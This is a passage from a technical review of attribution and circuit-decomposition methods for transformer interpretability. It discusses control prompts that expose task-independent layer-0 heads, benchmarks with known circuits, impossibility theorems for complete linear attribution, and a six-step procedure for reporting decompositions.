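| Previous-token heads to induction heads | key | 3 (98%) | value: 9 (88%) |

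UNPACK recovers all the named connections, though the contrast between routes is sharp only in the first row. This is good evidence that dividing a score by its row or column totals identifies the right inputs, but it doesn't support giving each route a third of the credit, because changing a route's weight would scale the credit of every head in that route equally and leave their ranks unchanged.

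A check on a second circuit is less convincing. This circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In the hand-found circuit, one MLP relies on six particular heads. The highest-ranked of the six had a median rank of 2 among 60 components, though the best of six components picked at random would average about 9. The lowest-ranked had a median rank of 31.

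### What the layer-0 heads revealed

The rankings above exclude the heads in the model's first layer, which Chen and colleagues call layer 0. When included, these heads dominate the top of most rankings. On the name task, the strongest layer-0 head supplied 13.3% of the credit entering the name movers, compared with 1.5% for the strongest S-inhibition head. A 5% threshold would keep the layer-0 head and drop the S-inhibition head, even though patching had already established its role.

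Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on matched control prompts with three different names, where the model has nothing to suppress. In layers 2 to 6, components from the hand-found circuit appeared among the inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the control prompts, while the frequency of the layer-0 components hardly changed. This comparison showed that the layer-0 heads are unrelated to the task, which the credits on the original prompts do not show.

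Individual heads show the same contrast. A duplicate-token head in layer 3 supplied 4.4% of the credit entering the S-inhibition heads on the name task, but only 0.2% on the controls. One layer-0 head supplied 10.8% on the name task and 14.7% on the controls.

Chen and colleagues compare the layer-0 components to a bias term because these components contribute on every prompt. The model may well need them, so crediting them isn't necessarily an error, but it doesn't identify a circuit for this task. A mean reference computed over the control prompts would also hide this constant contribution. Both remedies require a version of the task with its key feature removed, which Chen and colleagues didn't have for the year task.

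### Networks whose circuit is known

A network with a known circuit provides a reference that doesn't come from patching. *InterpBench* contains 86 such transformers, nearly all trained to carry out a small program. Its published evaluation used 16 of them to test ACDC, subnetwork probing (a pruning method), and attribution patching with either the ordinary gradient or one averaged along a path.

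The two kinds of attribution patching come closest to a comparison of splitting rules, but both use the true derivative at every operation. The evaluation includes no forward decomposition such as CD-T or DePass. Apparently no study has yet changed one rule at a time on these networks. Arras and colleagues trained small LSTMs to add numbers, which allowed a direct comparison of product rules. However, the correct answer for the inputs was known from the task, and nobody had specified what the network did internally.

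Such networks are also hard to make. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) started with 30 candidate programs and ended with eight usable networks. In 21 cases the trained transformer did not reproduce its program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program took too long to compile. Sarpong and Commey describe an easier way to get known answers for tokens, which is to plant a shortcut. The researcher adds words that give away the label to the training text, confirms that the model relies on them, and checks whether they rank near the top by credit.

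Even a known circuit shows only which components belong to it. If a network is built to compute xy, both factors are in its circuit. This counts against signal-takes-all, which gives one factor nothing, but it doesn't show whether an equal split of 3 and 3 is better than the ratio rule's 2.4 and 3.6.

### What complete and linear credits cannot show

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for some questions about a model's behaviour, the credits from any complete and linear method may be no better than random guessing. One such question is whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output. The result covers integrated gradients and SHAP, and it holds however a method divides interactions.

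A complete decomposition can give a source the same credit in two functions that respond in opposite directions to a small change in that source. Let f(z) = z, and let g rise linearly from 0 to 2 as z goes from 0 to 0.5, then fall linearly to 1 at z = 1. Both functions are 0 at z = 0 and 1 at z = 1, so by completeness the source gets a credit of 1 in each. Yet at z = 1 a small increase in z raises f and lowers g. The plain gradient, which isn't complete, does differ between them, with slopes of 1 and −2 at that point. By linearity, the argument extends to sums of such functions, one for each source.

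The argument assumes that the class of possible models includes functions with enough bends, a condition that neural networks easily meet. It also assumes that the reference does not lie entirely within the neighbourhood that the question is about.

This example has no interaction, so a better splitting rule wouldn't help. The credit of 1 correctly measures how much either output falls when z moves to its reference, but it doesn't measure the effect of small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first, then running the model repeatedly on suitably changed inputs. In their experiments, complete and linear methods often came close to random guessing.

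The theorem concerns what cannot be learned from the credits that a complete and linear method assigns. Such methods exist, and integrated gradients is one. Sarpong and Commey therefore misread the theorem when they summarize it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

Later papers mostly extend the result or look for ways around it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be, measured by how well that set can fit random labels. By this standard, gradients are uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, but become informative when both the slope and its rate of change have known limits. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative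 for shallow trees.

Günther and colleagues' other solution is to guarantee that the explanation changes only slowly around the input. For a decomposition, one could at least repeat the analysis on slightly altered prompts, although a few repetitions wouldn't provide that guarantee.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that crediting single features fails even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes crediting groups instead. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the usual attribution axioms tend to produce similar credits, so agreement between two such methods is weak evidence that either is right.

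The theorem limits what anyone can infer from the credits alone. Circuit researchers can also change activations inside the network and observe the result.

### A procedure for reporting a decomposition

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, so readers can see the assumptions behind the scores. Reports on transformers need more detail because each operation has its own splitting rule. The following steps cover the choices that most often change a circuit.

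1. State the parts, the reference point, the treatment of biases, the output being explained and the rule for each operation. For a mean reference, name the dataset. This catches comparisons between methods that share a name but not their rules, such as the two versions of RelP, and gaps such as the missing normalization rule in CD-T's equations.
2. Compare the total credit before and after each operation. This catches coding errors, doubled products and credit that a floor or a softmax rule discards.
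3. Repeat the analysis on control prompts that lack the key feature of the task. This catches components that get high credit on any prompt, like UNPACK's layer-0 heads.
4. Rerun the analysis with a second rule for the operation that matters most. To find that operation, change one rule at a time on a few prompts and see which change alters the ranking most. The second rule has to treat the interaction differently: at a GELU with a zero reference, replacing the ratio rule with integrated gradients changes nothing. This catches conclusions that depend on the rule.
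5. Keep the threshold or the circuit size fixed, and mark every component that enters or leaves. This catches changes in membership that a similar overall performance would hide.
6. Patch the marked components, first one at a time and then together with others that may do the same job, since self-repair can hide the effect of a single change. This catches components that have credit but no effect, and components that a rule wrongly left out.

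The attention head with sources A and B shows how the last three steps work. At a threshold of 0.2, B is in the circuit under the Shapley split but not with frozen attention weights, so it gets a mark. B sets the attention scores, and removing it roughly halves the output, which is a good reason to keep it in the circuit. The intervention doesn't establish whether B's share is 0.241, as under the Shapley split, or 0.151, as under integrated gradients, so any report of B's share needs to state the rule used.
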